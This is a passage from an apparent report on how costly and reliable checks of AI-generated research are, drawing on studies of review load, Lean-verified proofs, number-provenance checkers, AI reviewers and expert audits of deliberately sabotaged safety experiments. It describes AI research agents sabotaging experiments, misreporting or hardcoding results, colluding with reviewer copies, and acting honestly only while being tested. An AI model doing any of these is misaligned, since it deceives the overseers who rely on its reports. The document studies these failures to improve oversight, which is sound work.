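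The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues estimated the effect of AI by comparing each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracting the change over the same months among other developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

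Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. Over the study period, review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
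| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

If the shares and the growth in volume are measured from the same baseline, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by roughly two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers mostly coped by looking less closely. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

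The company saw no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, which would weaken the case for full checking. He and colleagues are more cautious, because these measures miss undetected defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. Research provides even less feedback about errors. Users often notice and report faulty code, but a false conclusion that an attack does not work may go unnoticed until someone tries the attack.

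The extra burden per change was modest. After the target was set, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code took reviewers 11.8% more rounds than human-written code. These studies compare reviews of one kind of code with reviews of another, so they cannot show whether a thorough review costs as much as writing the code.

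### Research that is cheaper to check

Even the people who describe the problem do not want full checks on everything. Feng and Liu would accept a formatting change at a glance and save careful verification for claims such as statistical results. Celik and Al-Hashimi think exhaustive verification would halt science. They would require checks at "decision gates", where the next step depends on a claim, and let an accountable person accept whatever remains unchecked. Selective checking saves a great deal of work on exploratory experiments and abandoned ideas, but it does not reduce the work of checking results that a laboratory relies on to make a release or drop a safeguard.

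For those results, an auditor can sometimes reuse what they learned from earlier projects. Suppose it takes 40 hours to understand a training pipeline and five more to check each experiment that uses it. Checking a single experiment takes 45 hours, but checking 20 takes an average of seven hours each. The saving is largest for long series of similar work, such as the same safety tests on successive models. It disappears for one-off designs or when agents write new code for every project, so a laboratory that wants the saving has to make its agents use shared code. A flaw in that code would affect all 20 experiments, so it is worth auditing especially carefully.

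Feng and Liu's argument also applies better to a script that a person could have written directly than to research that involves a long search. Gusev and Bernal Neira recount that an Anthropic model produced more than 600 initial ideas on the way to a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open since 1859. A reviewer has to check only the final argument, and a machine-checked proof can greatly reduce that work. Improvements in a score can also take little work to check, because the auditor can measure the new system on data that the agent never saw.

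In safety research, the saving often depends on what the agent concludes. If the agent reports that an attack works, the laboratory can check by running it. A report that an attack does not work is harder to check, because a better attempt might have succeeded. The auditor has to know what a better attempt would look like, which brings back most of the cost that Feng and Liu describe. A report that a model has no hidden aims is hard to check for the same reason.

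These savings help least with conceptual safety arguments. A laboratory may have only a few of these arguments, but it cannot dismiss them as unimportant, because its decision to build or release a system can depend on them. Auditors can reuse some of their understanding when the same assumptions recur, but they have no decisive experiment or proof to settle the matter. Two experts could each spend as long on an argument as it took to produce and still disagree. The verdict would then be unreliable even if the audit budget equaled the cost of the research.

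Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first and using it to improve evaluation methods. Part of that work would be studying how AI systems behave on tasks people can check, to learn how far to trust the same systems on tasks people cannot check.

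## The view that AI systems can do most of the checking

AI systems could also do the checking themselves. An agent that can write code, run experiments and search the literature can also read code, repeat experiments and look up citations, so AI should lower the cost of reviewing research as well as producing it. The expert time needed for checking would then not have to grow with the amount of research produced.

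In the earlier example, a tenfold fall in the cost of research raised the oversight tax from 5.5% to 19%, because each expert audit still took ten hours. Suppose the laboratory uses the saving to generate 1,000 projects for what 100 used to cost. Auditing 10% of them would take 100 expert audits instead of ten. If the laboratory keeps to ten expert audits and relies on model review for the other projects, the tax falls to 3.7%. Whether this is a real saving depends on how many of the flaws that the other 90 expert audits would have caught are caught by the models.

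What an automated check can establish depends on the kind of check. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true, and a tracing program can establish that a number in a report came from the experiment the report describes. A model that reads the report and gives its opinion establishes neither, but it can address whether the experiment was any good, which the other methods leave out. Ding and colleagues rank the ways of verifying a result by strength, with formal proof checkers first, then tests that a computer can run and physical measurements. They place human judgement and a model's opinion near the bottom.

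### Formal proof and the Navier–Stokes result

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million Millennium Prize for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model reached the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into the language of Lean, a program that verifies every step, and check it there.

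Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or by adding an axiom, but a reader can search for both. If the proof contains neither, it hardly matters whether the model that wrote it is trustworthy. Lean rejects a false step whether the model made it carelessly or on purpose, and it protects against sabotage better than any other kind of automated check.

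The checking took about a fifth as long as the research, but it may have cost at least as much. OpenAI gave no dollar figure, so the comparison rests on two guesses. A reader's comment under the blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) put the compute for the formalisation at $1 million to $2 million, and estimated that doing the same work by hand, at 132,800 person-hours, would cost about ten times as much. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that OpenAI's own computing cost for the run that found the proof was near $1 million.

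People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what mathematicians meant. If the Lean file defined the force on the fluid so loosely that the force could become infinite, breakdown would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. An expert therefore has to read the formal statement and every definition it uses, which is usually far less work than following the proof. The expert also has to check whether the theorem answers the question people care about. The official problem has four versions, and OpenAI claims to have settled the two in which a smooth outside force may act on the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that most people mean the versions without a force.

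The written paper may be wrong even when the formal theorem is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, but the proof that a reader would see was still wrong.

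Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes release. One lemma in the paper controls the derivatives of a function by using four more derivatives of the input, whereas the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. For another bound, the Lean proof uses a different argument and reaches a different inequality. They claim only that the Lean proof is no evidence for the paper's intermediate steps, not that the paper is wrong. The difference doesn't matter to a laboratory that needs just the final theorem, but anyone who uses the four-derivative bound in a new proof would be relying on a result that Lean has verified only in a weaker form.

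They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, which a faithful translation requires, is in general harder than deciding whether a computer program will ever stop, a problem no algorithm can solve for every program. But this is a worst-case result, so it is of little use for estimating how often translations of real papers go wrong.

Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check has given mathematicians confidence in the theorem. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe that the proof is technically correct but have learned little from its 166 pages, which one of them described as "not written for humans". The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled", and called its evaluation process deliberately unhurried. Independent review was still incomplete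 when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote later that month. The first two papers to build on the construction did not check it.

There is now much more to review. The Next Web reported that in October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Reading all 722 would take one person more than eight years at three working days each, the rate Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed for their own corpus. Reviewers can concentrate on the statement where there is a Lean proof, but they need to read the other manuscripts in full. OpenAI has set up an advisory group of mathematicians to help with review, but NPR reported that the group will not advise the company on how fast to produce new results.

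Little AI research consists of theorems. Some of it has a partial substitute for proof, because a laboratory can test a new program and keep it only if it passes. But of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, nine ran in a closed loop, feeding results back into further work, and seven of those only repeated runs mechanically. None of the systems built on language models had an externally validated check inside the loop.

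### Tracing numbers to their source

A less demanding check is whether the numbers in a report come from the experiments it describes. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a public benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, assessed the integrity of each of the 135 submissions four times, and only 21 passed. Most failures were mismatches between what the paper reported and what the agent did, such as a claim of 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320. Outright cheating was rare, with results written directly into the code in about 1% of the relevant checks.

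Alfaqeeh and colleagues then examined 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 211 that were results rather than settings or other figures, 53 lacked proper support. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 that matched only a log line recording how many seconds a step had taken.

An agent's files can hold thousands of values, so nearly any number will match something. A program that only searches the files for each reported number is therefore almost useless, and it accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported values to make them wrong, 88% still matched.

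Their own checker also compares words. It takes the set of words around the number in the paper, *C*, and the set of words that label a matching entry in the result files, *E*, and calculates

**s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)**

where the bars count the words in a set. The score is high when the paper and the label share many words, and low when the label is long and generic. The checker then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different numbers as decoys. At its strict setting, it certifies the original only if the score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

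For instance, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". The match had a score of 0.38, no decoy matched it, and the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 entries. The best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result.

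Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries, and asked it to judge each number. The table compares the methods on the 211 results. A number counts as flagged if the method does not accept it.

| Method | Catch rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the files for the number | 6% | 0% |
| Provenance checker | 87% | 51% |
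| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 5% |

The checker's false-positive rate would be about 65% in an ordinary set of numbers, which would contain fewer certified ones than the sample did. A number it fails to certify is still more likely than not to be supported, so the checker is mainly useful for identifying numbers that experts can skip, which are only about 23% of the total. The benchmark submissions averaged 147 numbers each, so a person or another model would still have to trace about 113 per submission.

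Certification also doesn't show whether the experiment was sound. The saboteur in the Redwood study who left out prefilling could have reported every number accurately and still reached a false conclusion. And because the agent writes its own result files, a dishonest one could put false labels in them. The checker is better suited to catching honest mistakes, and a developer can prevent many of those more cheaply by inserting numbers into the report directly from the result files.

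### A model's opinion of the research

There is less evidence that AI reviewers can judge whether an agent ran the right experiment. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference submissions. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original submissions then graded the agents' papers. They scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

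AI reviewers had been reading the drafts all along. One was a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and a review form, and the others were outside reviewing tools. The separate agent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections the experts raised later, including the use of hand-picked test cases, but it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers the experts rejected outright, and it listed the fatal problems among minor ones. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents writing the papers gave that verdict too much weight.

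These rejections cannot show that AI reviewers tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts, and one that rejected nine papers in ten at random would have rejected both 81% of the time. Two bad papers provide a little evidence about the catch rate but none about the false-positive rate, and calculating an AUROC requires at least one good paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the AI reviewer again rejected the drafts, but this added a third weak paper, so the test still lacked a good one.

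More encouragingly, the main agent in their logs, which had instructions to double-check the helper agents' work, found all five cases of invented or misreported results before the final draft. These are only the cases that Kirgis and colleagues noticed, so the share of such errors that the main agent catches is unknown.

SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, measures error-finding more directly. It contains 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported were real. If those rates apply to the whole set, o3 found about 19 errors and raised about 300 false alarms, so an expert who had to sort through them would save little time. Models also rarely found the same errors when the researchers repeated the test.

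Models have improved a great deal since o3, so its SPOT result is a starting point, not an estimate of what current models can do. Claude Opus 5.5 had a much higher catch rate in the tracing study, 64%, but that task was easier because Opus had to compare a number with three candidate entries, whereas a model taking SPOT had to search a whole paper for the error.

Repeating a review with the same model does not show whether the verdict is right. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions that GPT-6 Astra had judged. Each model was highly consistent when it repeated a review, yet Astra passed six of the 30 and Opus passed twelve. No expert ruled on the disagreements, so nobody knows which model was more accurate.

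Astra also based its verdicts on only a few numbers per paper. It gave one agent, which ran on Opus 5.5, high marks for integrity, but the provenance checker could certify only 14% of that agent's numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent reported its headline figures correctly but was less careful with the rest.

An AI reviewer that handles ordinary papers well may still fail on papers written to mislead it. Ananya (2026) reported on this weakness for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*. The weakness is especially concerning inside a laboratory, where an agent may be able to submit its report to the reviewer many times and keep the version that passes.

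### Whether the checker can be trusted

A reviewer built on the same model as the researcher is likely to miss the same things. If the model lacks the information that prefilling strengthens an attack, it will leave prefilling out as a researcher and fail to flag the omission as a reviewer. It may also favour its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that language models recognise and prefer text they have written. In the regrading, Opus was more lenient than Astra towards every developer's agents and most lenient towards those of Anthropic, its own developer. The difference between developers could have been due to chance.

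If the concern is sabotage, the laboratory also has to consider whether the reviewer is honest. Suppose a weak but trusted model catches 20% of flaws, and the newest model catches 70% when it reviews honestly. The newest model is the better choice for finding honest mistakes. For sabotage, the choice depends on how likely the newest model is to review honestly given that the researcher has sabotaged the project. If that chance is below about 29%, the weak model catches more. When the researcher is a copy of the reviewer, the chance could be close to zero, because whatever led one copy to sabotage the project may lead the other to approve it.

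The newest model can still be useful, because someone else can verify the flaws it reports. If it reports that the code drops half the training data, an expert or a trusted model can check the relevant lines. There is no similar way to verify an approval. A laboratory that distrusts its newest model can therefore follow up its warnings but should give little weight to its approvals. Formal proof avoids this problem because the approval comes from Lean, a proof checker, instead of the model.

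A reviewing model from a different developer is less likely to share the aims or blind spots of the model that did the research. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study by Song in which review by a different model could reveal errors that review by the same model missed, although the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so different models may still overlook the same flaws. A company may also be unwilling to show unpublished research to a competitor's model.

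Combining different procedures may help more than combining different models. In the tracing study, 129 of the 211 numbers had not been used to tune the methods, and 35 of those lacked proper support. The provenance checker wrongly accepted six of the 35, and Opus wrongly accepted eleven. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have wrongly accepted about two of the same numbers, but they had only one in common. Both accepted 52 of the 129 numbers, and 51 of those had proper support, but requiring both to accept left nearly half of the supported numbers unconfirmed. The sample is small, and Opus saw only the entries that the checker had retrieved, so the two were not fully independent. The result is still good evidence that a simple program and a language model make different mistakes, at least when nobody is trying to deceive them.

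Experts can also audit the AI reviewers instead of auditing more of the research. If a laboratory plants 50 flaws among its ordinary projects and the reviewer finds all 50, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 94% of flaws of that kind. The test can stay the same size as research output grows, so expert time need not grow either, as this view holds. Rereading a sample of approved projects would be a weaker test, because the experts may miss the same flaws as the reviewer.

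The 94% applies only to flaws like the planted ones, and a saboteur has good reason to use a kind the experts did not think of. An untrustworthy reviewer may also recognise the test and work honestly until the test ends.

Training can also make the result out of date. Kirgis and colleagues point out that developers could make quick progress by using a reliable automated judge of research to train their agents. The agents would then learn to score well with that judge, including in ways that do not improve the research, as Wang and colleagues' small model did with its imperfect scorer. A laboratory that wants to rely on a reviewer for audits would have to keep it out of training and test it again whenever the research agents change.

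## How many expert hours an audit takes and what it finds

A laboratory deciding how much checking to leave to models needs to know what experts find in the same projects and how long they take. Two studies from 2026 measured both for sabotaged AI research. Peer review, in which researchers read a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, provides a baseline from ordinary science.

### Peer review as a baseline

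*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimated that reviewers for scholarly journals worked about 131 million hours in 2020. The estimate assumes six hours per review, the middle of three figures from earlier surveys (5, 6 and 8.5 hours). Journals published 4.7 million articles that year, so that is about 28 hours per published article, including time spent on rejected submissions. The number of reviews is also an estimate, because nobody has a full count.

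More recent figures for hours per review are lower. In *Scientific sinkhole*, LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues (2023) surveyed 308 reviewers and found a median of four hours for a first review and two for a revised version. A first review cost $179 at the reviewers' wages. In *Examining uncertainty in journal peer reviewers' recommendations*, Barnett, Allen and colleagues (2024) found a median of three hours at three journals, with the middle half of reviewers taking two to six. Reviewers averaged 3.5 hours in a trial of a new review format (*Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes*) and just under two in a training trial at the British Medical Journal (*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*).

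Machine-learning conferences need many expert hours at once. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review. At that rate, with three reviews per paper, the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS 2026 would take about 184,000 expert hours.

The median review times from LeBlanc and colleagues add up to ten hours per accepted article if each gets two first reviews and one re-review, as Aczel and colleagues assume. The earlier cost example also allowed ten hours for one audit, but peer reviewers spend their time on the paper and rarely see the research trace.

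Reviewers catch a minority of the errors in those hours. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite controlled trials in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had put into a manuscript, and training helped little. In a 1998 experiment described in *The Peer Review Process*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into one paper, and no reviewer found more than five. Reviewers also disagree about whether a paper is good enough to accept. Arbuzov and colleagues recount that NeurIPS has twice given a sample of submissions to two separate committees, and each time the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

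A review of this length leaves out most of what an auditor would want to check. Reviewers seldom have the data or the code and would not have time to go through them anyway, according to *(Errors in statistical tests)3*. At ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, each paper gets about four reviews, but the conference does not re-run the experiments behind reported benchmark scores (*Execution and Evaluation*, 2026).

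Checking a paper's numbers takes much longer than reviewing it. In *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026), a human team spent about 45 hours trying to reproduce the tables and a figure from one 1996 paper. That is about eleven times the median time for a first review in the survey by LeBlanc and colleagues.

### Two hours with a codebase

An auditor of AI research has the code but must look for flaws that somebody may have hidden on purpose. *Auditing Sabotage Bench* (Gan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI models detect such flaws, using nine machine-learning codebases. Human auditors with AI help and two hours per audit achieved an AUROC of 0.68, while the best AI model achieved 0.77. The humans' first guess located the sabotage in 38% of cases, compared with 42% for the best model.

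At that rate, a laboratory would pay for a little over five expert hours per flaw located if every codebase contained one, and many more if most codebases were sound.

Shenoy and colleagues see two problems with this kind of test. The saboteur can make only small changes to existing code, whereas an agent that runs a whole project can also choose a poor experiment or misreport the results. The codebases also come from published work, so a model may notice the discrepancy because it remembers the original result from its training, which could explain some of the best model's lead over the human auditors.

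### Ninety minutes with a whole project

The Redwood study avoided both problems by starting ten new safety experiments. One researcher answered each question honestly and then, for nine of the ten, produced one or two sabotaged versions that reached a different conclusion. The auditors had ten honest traces to examine and twelve sabotaged ones, which contained 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 16 of the flaws as minor and 17 as major, because leaving any of those 17 in place would seriously distort the main conclusion.

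The 25 auditors completed 104 audits, with three to six for each trace. No auditor saw two versions of the same experiment. The organisers told them that each trace had a 50% chance of being sabotaged, and guaranteed that the research question and the compute limits were genuine. All auditors had the full research trace, and most also had a tool for browsing it and two audits that Claude Opus 4.8 had written in advance. They could use any AI agent released by June 2026 and run experiments without a compute limit.

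An audit consisted of three 30-minute blocks of active work. After each block, the auditor recorded a probability of sabotage and five guesses at what was wrong, with a proposed fix for each. The clock stopped while an agent or experiment ran unattended and while the auditor wrote the report, so an employer would pay for more than 90 minutes. After the last report, the auditor learned the truth about the trace, which is feedback that auditors in a real laboratory would rarely get.

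Even with this help, the auditors barely distinguished sabotaged traces from honest ones. Their median probability of sabotage was 54% for the sabotaged traces and 40% for the honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.77, so the true figure could be below chance or above the 0.68 that Gan and colleagues measured. By average squared error, the auditors' probabilities were slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

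If a laboratory flags every trace that an auditor considers at least 50% likely to be sabotaged, these audits catch 55% of sabotaged traces and wrongly flag 35% of unsabotaged ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% raises the two rates to 82% and 73%. How well audits deter sabotage depends on the gap between these rates, which is at most about 20 percentage points at the thresholds the study reports.

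The auditors rarely worked out what was wrong. Across all audits, they had 155 chances to identify a planted flaw. They missed 114 (74%), partly identified 14 (9%) and fully identified 27 (17%). The catch rate per project is higher or lower, depending on what counts as a catch.

| What counts as a catch | Share of the 55 audits of sabotaged traces |
|---|---|
| The auditor considers sabotage at least 50% likely | 55% |
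| The auditor fully identifies at least one major flaw | 31% |
| The auditor fully identifies every major flaw | 15% |

The catch rate of 0.2 in the earlier sampling examples is within this range. If every project were sabotaged, auditors this good would spend about five hours of active work for each project in which they fully diagnosed a major flaw, and about ten for each project in which they diagnosed all of them.

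An auditor who finds one serious flaw may stop too early. In one trace, four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two. A laboratory that corrected that flaw and relied on the result could still have reached the wrong conclusion. Auditors were also hardly more suspicious of reports that departed further from the honest version (a correlation of 0.10).

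### AI auditors on the same projects

Shenoy and colleagues also had nine AI models audit every trace twice, with different instructions each time. The models could not run experiments, did not see the Opus 4.8 audits and received no feedback. The table compares the human auditors with two of the strongest models, weighting all 33 flaws equally.

| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Score with half credit for partial diagnoses |
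|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with AI help | 0.59 | 17% | 22% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 37% |

With only ten experiments, the models' lead is uncertain. The researchers recalculated the results 4,000 times, drawing the experiments at random with repeats allowed. Astra, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, each beat the humans on identification in 94% to 96.5% of the recalculations, and on AUROC in 73% to 95%. The 95% interval for each model's lead includes zero on both measures, although only narrowly for identification. The researchers had developed the models' instructions on four of the ten experiments, which might have given the models an advantage. But when they left those four out, Fable 5.1 reached an AUROC of 0.79, and the humans fell to 0.51.

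The human auditors worked with older models, and the study did not test an expert working with Astra or Fable 5.1, but it does give a rough idea of what the experts added to the AI help they had. The Opus 4.8 audits they received individually averaged 27.9% on the major flaws, with half credit for partial diagnoses. The auditors could read these audits and then investigate for 90 minutes, yet they scored 25.2%. By this measure, the expert time produced no visible improvement over the supplied audits. Some auditors may have ignored them. Only 21 of 93 responses about which tools had been useful mentioned the supplied audits, although others may have used them without saying so.

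Experts found some things that the models missed, including one flaw that no model identified even partly. If a laboratory takes the better diagnosis for each flaw, adding a human audit to one by Fable 5.1 raises the score on major flaws from 44% to 52%. Adding a second Fable 5.1 audit with different instructions instead raises it to 56% and takes no expert time. The pattern for Astra is similar. A laboratory that trusts the model would therefore do better on average to run it again before paying for 90 minutes with an expert.

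More capable models generally identified more of the flaws. Across the nine models, the correlation between flaw identification and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of model ability, was 0.84. The models' scores are therefore likely to go out of date sooner than the human ones. Even combined, the human and AI reports left 13 of the 33 flaws without a full diagnosis, including five major ones.

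### What more time finds

The human auditors gained little from working longer. Their AUROC rose from 0.51 in the 30-minute reports to 0.59 in the 90-minute reports, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.13 to 0.24. The number of fully identified flaws rose from 22 at 30 minutes to 27 at 60 minutes, and was still 27 at 90 minutes. Auditors also abandoned some correct answers, and only 13 of the 22 flaws fully identified at 30 minutes were still fully identified in the final report.

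Shenoy and colleagues then asked whether several short audits by different people would have found more than one long audit. They combined the reports on each trace and scored each flaw by its best diagnosis in any report, with half credit for a partial diagnosis.

| Audits of one project | Active expert time | Major flaws | Minor flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 30 minutes | 0.5 hours | 20.9% | 14.3% |
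| One of 90 minutes | 1.5 hours | 25.2% | 18.4% |
| Three of 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Two of 90 minutes | 3 hours | 37.9% | 29.6% |
| Three of 90 minutes | 4.5 hours | 45.4% | 37.2% |

Three people whose short audits totaled 90 minutes found 39.0% of the major flaws, while one person working for 90 minutes found 25.2%. The three short audits also did slightly better than two 90-minute audits, which took twice as much expert time.

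If three auditors each find about 21% of the major flaws independently, together they should find about 51%, which is more than the three actually found. The shortfall suggests that some flaws were hard for everyone to find, so a laboratory cannot reach a high catch rate just by adding auditors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a similar result for models, in which the errors of nine model judges overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

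The 39.0% also depends on somebody being able to pick out the right diagnosis. The researchers could because they knew what the saboteur had planted, but a laboratory would have only the auditors' suggestions. On the sabotaged traces, the final reports contained 259 suggestions with a stated confidence, and only 64 of them matched a planted flaw. The auditors' median confidence was 30% in those 64 and 20% in the rest, so confidence is a poor guide to which suggestions to pursue.

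If short audits produce suggestions at the same rate, three of them will produce about 14, of which ten or eleven will match nothing the saboteur planted. Testing all 14 for half an hour each would add seven hours to an hour and a half of auditing. Testing could take less time, because auditors will sometimes make the same suggestion and an expert can dismiss some at a glance. Some of the unmatched suggestions may point to unintentional errors worth fixing.

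The comparison was recalculated from existing reports by auditors who knew from the start that they had 90 minutes. People with only 30 minutes might work differently. The study also did not count the extra time three people need to write three reports. A proper test would fix the total hours in advance and include a practical way to choose among the suggestions, as Shenoy and colleagues recommend.

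### False alarms when sabotage is rare

About half of the audits in the study were of sabotaged traces, probably a far larger share than a real laboratory would face. If *p* is the share of projects that are sabotaged, *d* the catch rate and *q* the false-positive rate, then

**share of flags that are correct = pd / [pd + (1 − p)q]**

Suppose experts audit 10,000 projects, of which 1% are sabotaged, and flag them at the rates the study measured for the 50% threshold. They will flag about 55 of the 100 sabotaged projects and 3,435 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only about 1.6% of the flagged projects will be sabotaged, compared with 1% of all projects, so the laboratory learns very little from a flag.

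The 10,000 audits take 15,000 hours of active work. Following up the flags takes another 34,900 hours if each one needs ten hours, and more than 98% of that time goes to false alarms. Altogether, the laboratory spends about 900 expert hours for each sabotaged project it flags.

A second audit does not help much. Suppose another auditor independently examines every flagged project, with the same detection and false-alarm rates. About 30 sabotaged projects and 1,190 sound ones will still be flagged, so 2.4% of the remaining flags are correct. This is a small improvement, and the second audit also clears 25 of the 55 sabotaged projects that the first had flagged.

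For half of the flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 35% to about 0.55%. A much higher threshold might achieve this, but it would catch very little, since the auditors gave a probability of 90% or more in only two of the 55 audits of sabotaged traces. They never did so in the 49 audits of honest traces, but with so few audits, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.55% would take about 540 audits of honest projects with no false alarms.

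Shenoy and colleagues present the 1.6% as an illustration, because auditors who know that sabotage is rare may behave differently. Such auditors would presumably flag fewer projects, but they would then miss more of the sabotage unless they became better at telling sabotaged projects from sound ones.

Follow-up hours can still be useful when a project wasn't sabotaged, because it may contain a serious mistake. If 20% of projects had a flaw that overturned the conclusion, and auditors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 28% of flags would be correct. This figure is only a guess, because the study did not measure how well auditors catch honest mistakes. Still, false alarms are a much smaller problem for a laboratory that audits for all serious errors than for one that looks only for sabotage.

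Auditors can also make mistakes, which someone then has to find. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an initiative to reproduce ICML papers. The initiative's organisers claimed that one paper's result was wrong, but withdrew the claim after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Better auditors and longer audits

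Some conditions in the Redwood study favoured the saboteur, who had already completed the honest version of each experiment and so knew which conclusion to steer away from. An agent working on a new question would often have to guess. When researchers at Redwood tried to predict the results of six of the experiments, they were fully correct on only about 40% of the points, weighted by importance. The saboteur also had unlimited time to think.

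The setup also favoured the auditors because the researcher had to sabotage every project in the sabotage condition and could not wait for the easiest ones. Shenoy and colleagues found that no human or model even partly identified any of the flaws in the two attacks that the researcher expected to be hardest to audit. Two attacks are too few to estimate a catch rate, but they suggest that the average could overstate how often auditors would catch a saboteur who chooses carefully. All of the attacks came from one person, so a different saboteur might be easier or harder to catch.

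The auditors ranged from people with little background in machine learning to experienced researchers. Among the 15 who described their experience and had a score for major flaws, experience had no clear relationship with performance. Auditors also did not become more accurate as they completed more audits. Both comparisons involve very few people, and the researchers think that auditors with more experience in AI safety might do significantly better. The study paid no bonus for correct answers, so it does not show how well auditors would do with more at stake.

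The largest gap in the evidence is on much longer audits. The study chose projects that a researcher could finish in less than two weeks. If one took 80 hours, a 90-minute audit would be about 2% of that time. The results therefore give reason to doubt that a brief expert inspection will catch sabotage, but they do not test Feng and Liu's claim that a proper check takes as much effort as the work itself.

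It is also unclear from the results how many hours would be enough. The auditors' score on major flaws rose by 4.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 9.4) in the hour between the first and last reports. If the score kept rising at that rate, an auditor would need about 13 more hours to reach 80%, or between 6 and 137 hours using the ends of the interval. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. After several days an auditor might understand the experiment well enough to see flaws that nobody found in 90 minutes, or might run out of ideas. A laboratory could test the effect of more time by planting flaws in a few of its own finished projects and giving some auditors a day and others a week to find them.

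## What model review and repeated experiments cost in compute

The computing cost of an audit varies widely. A model can read through a project for less than an expert charges for an hour, whereas repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original run.

### What sets the price of a model review

AI companies charge for their models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Text that the model reads has one price, and text that it writes, including its reasoning, has a higher one. If a model makes *n* independent passes over a project, and in each pass reads *R* million tokens and writes *W* million, the review costs

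**m = n × (R × p_R + W × p_W)**

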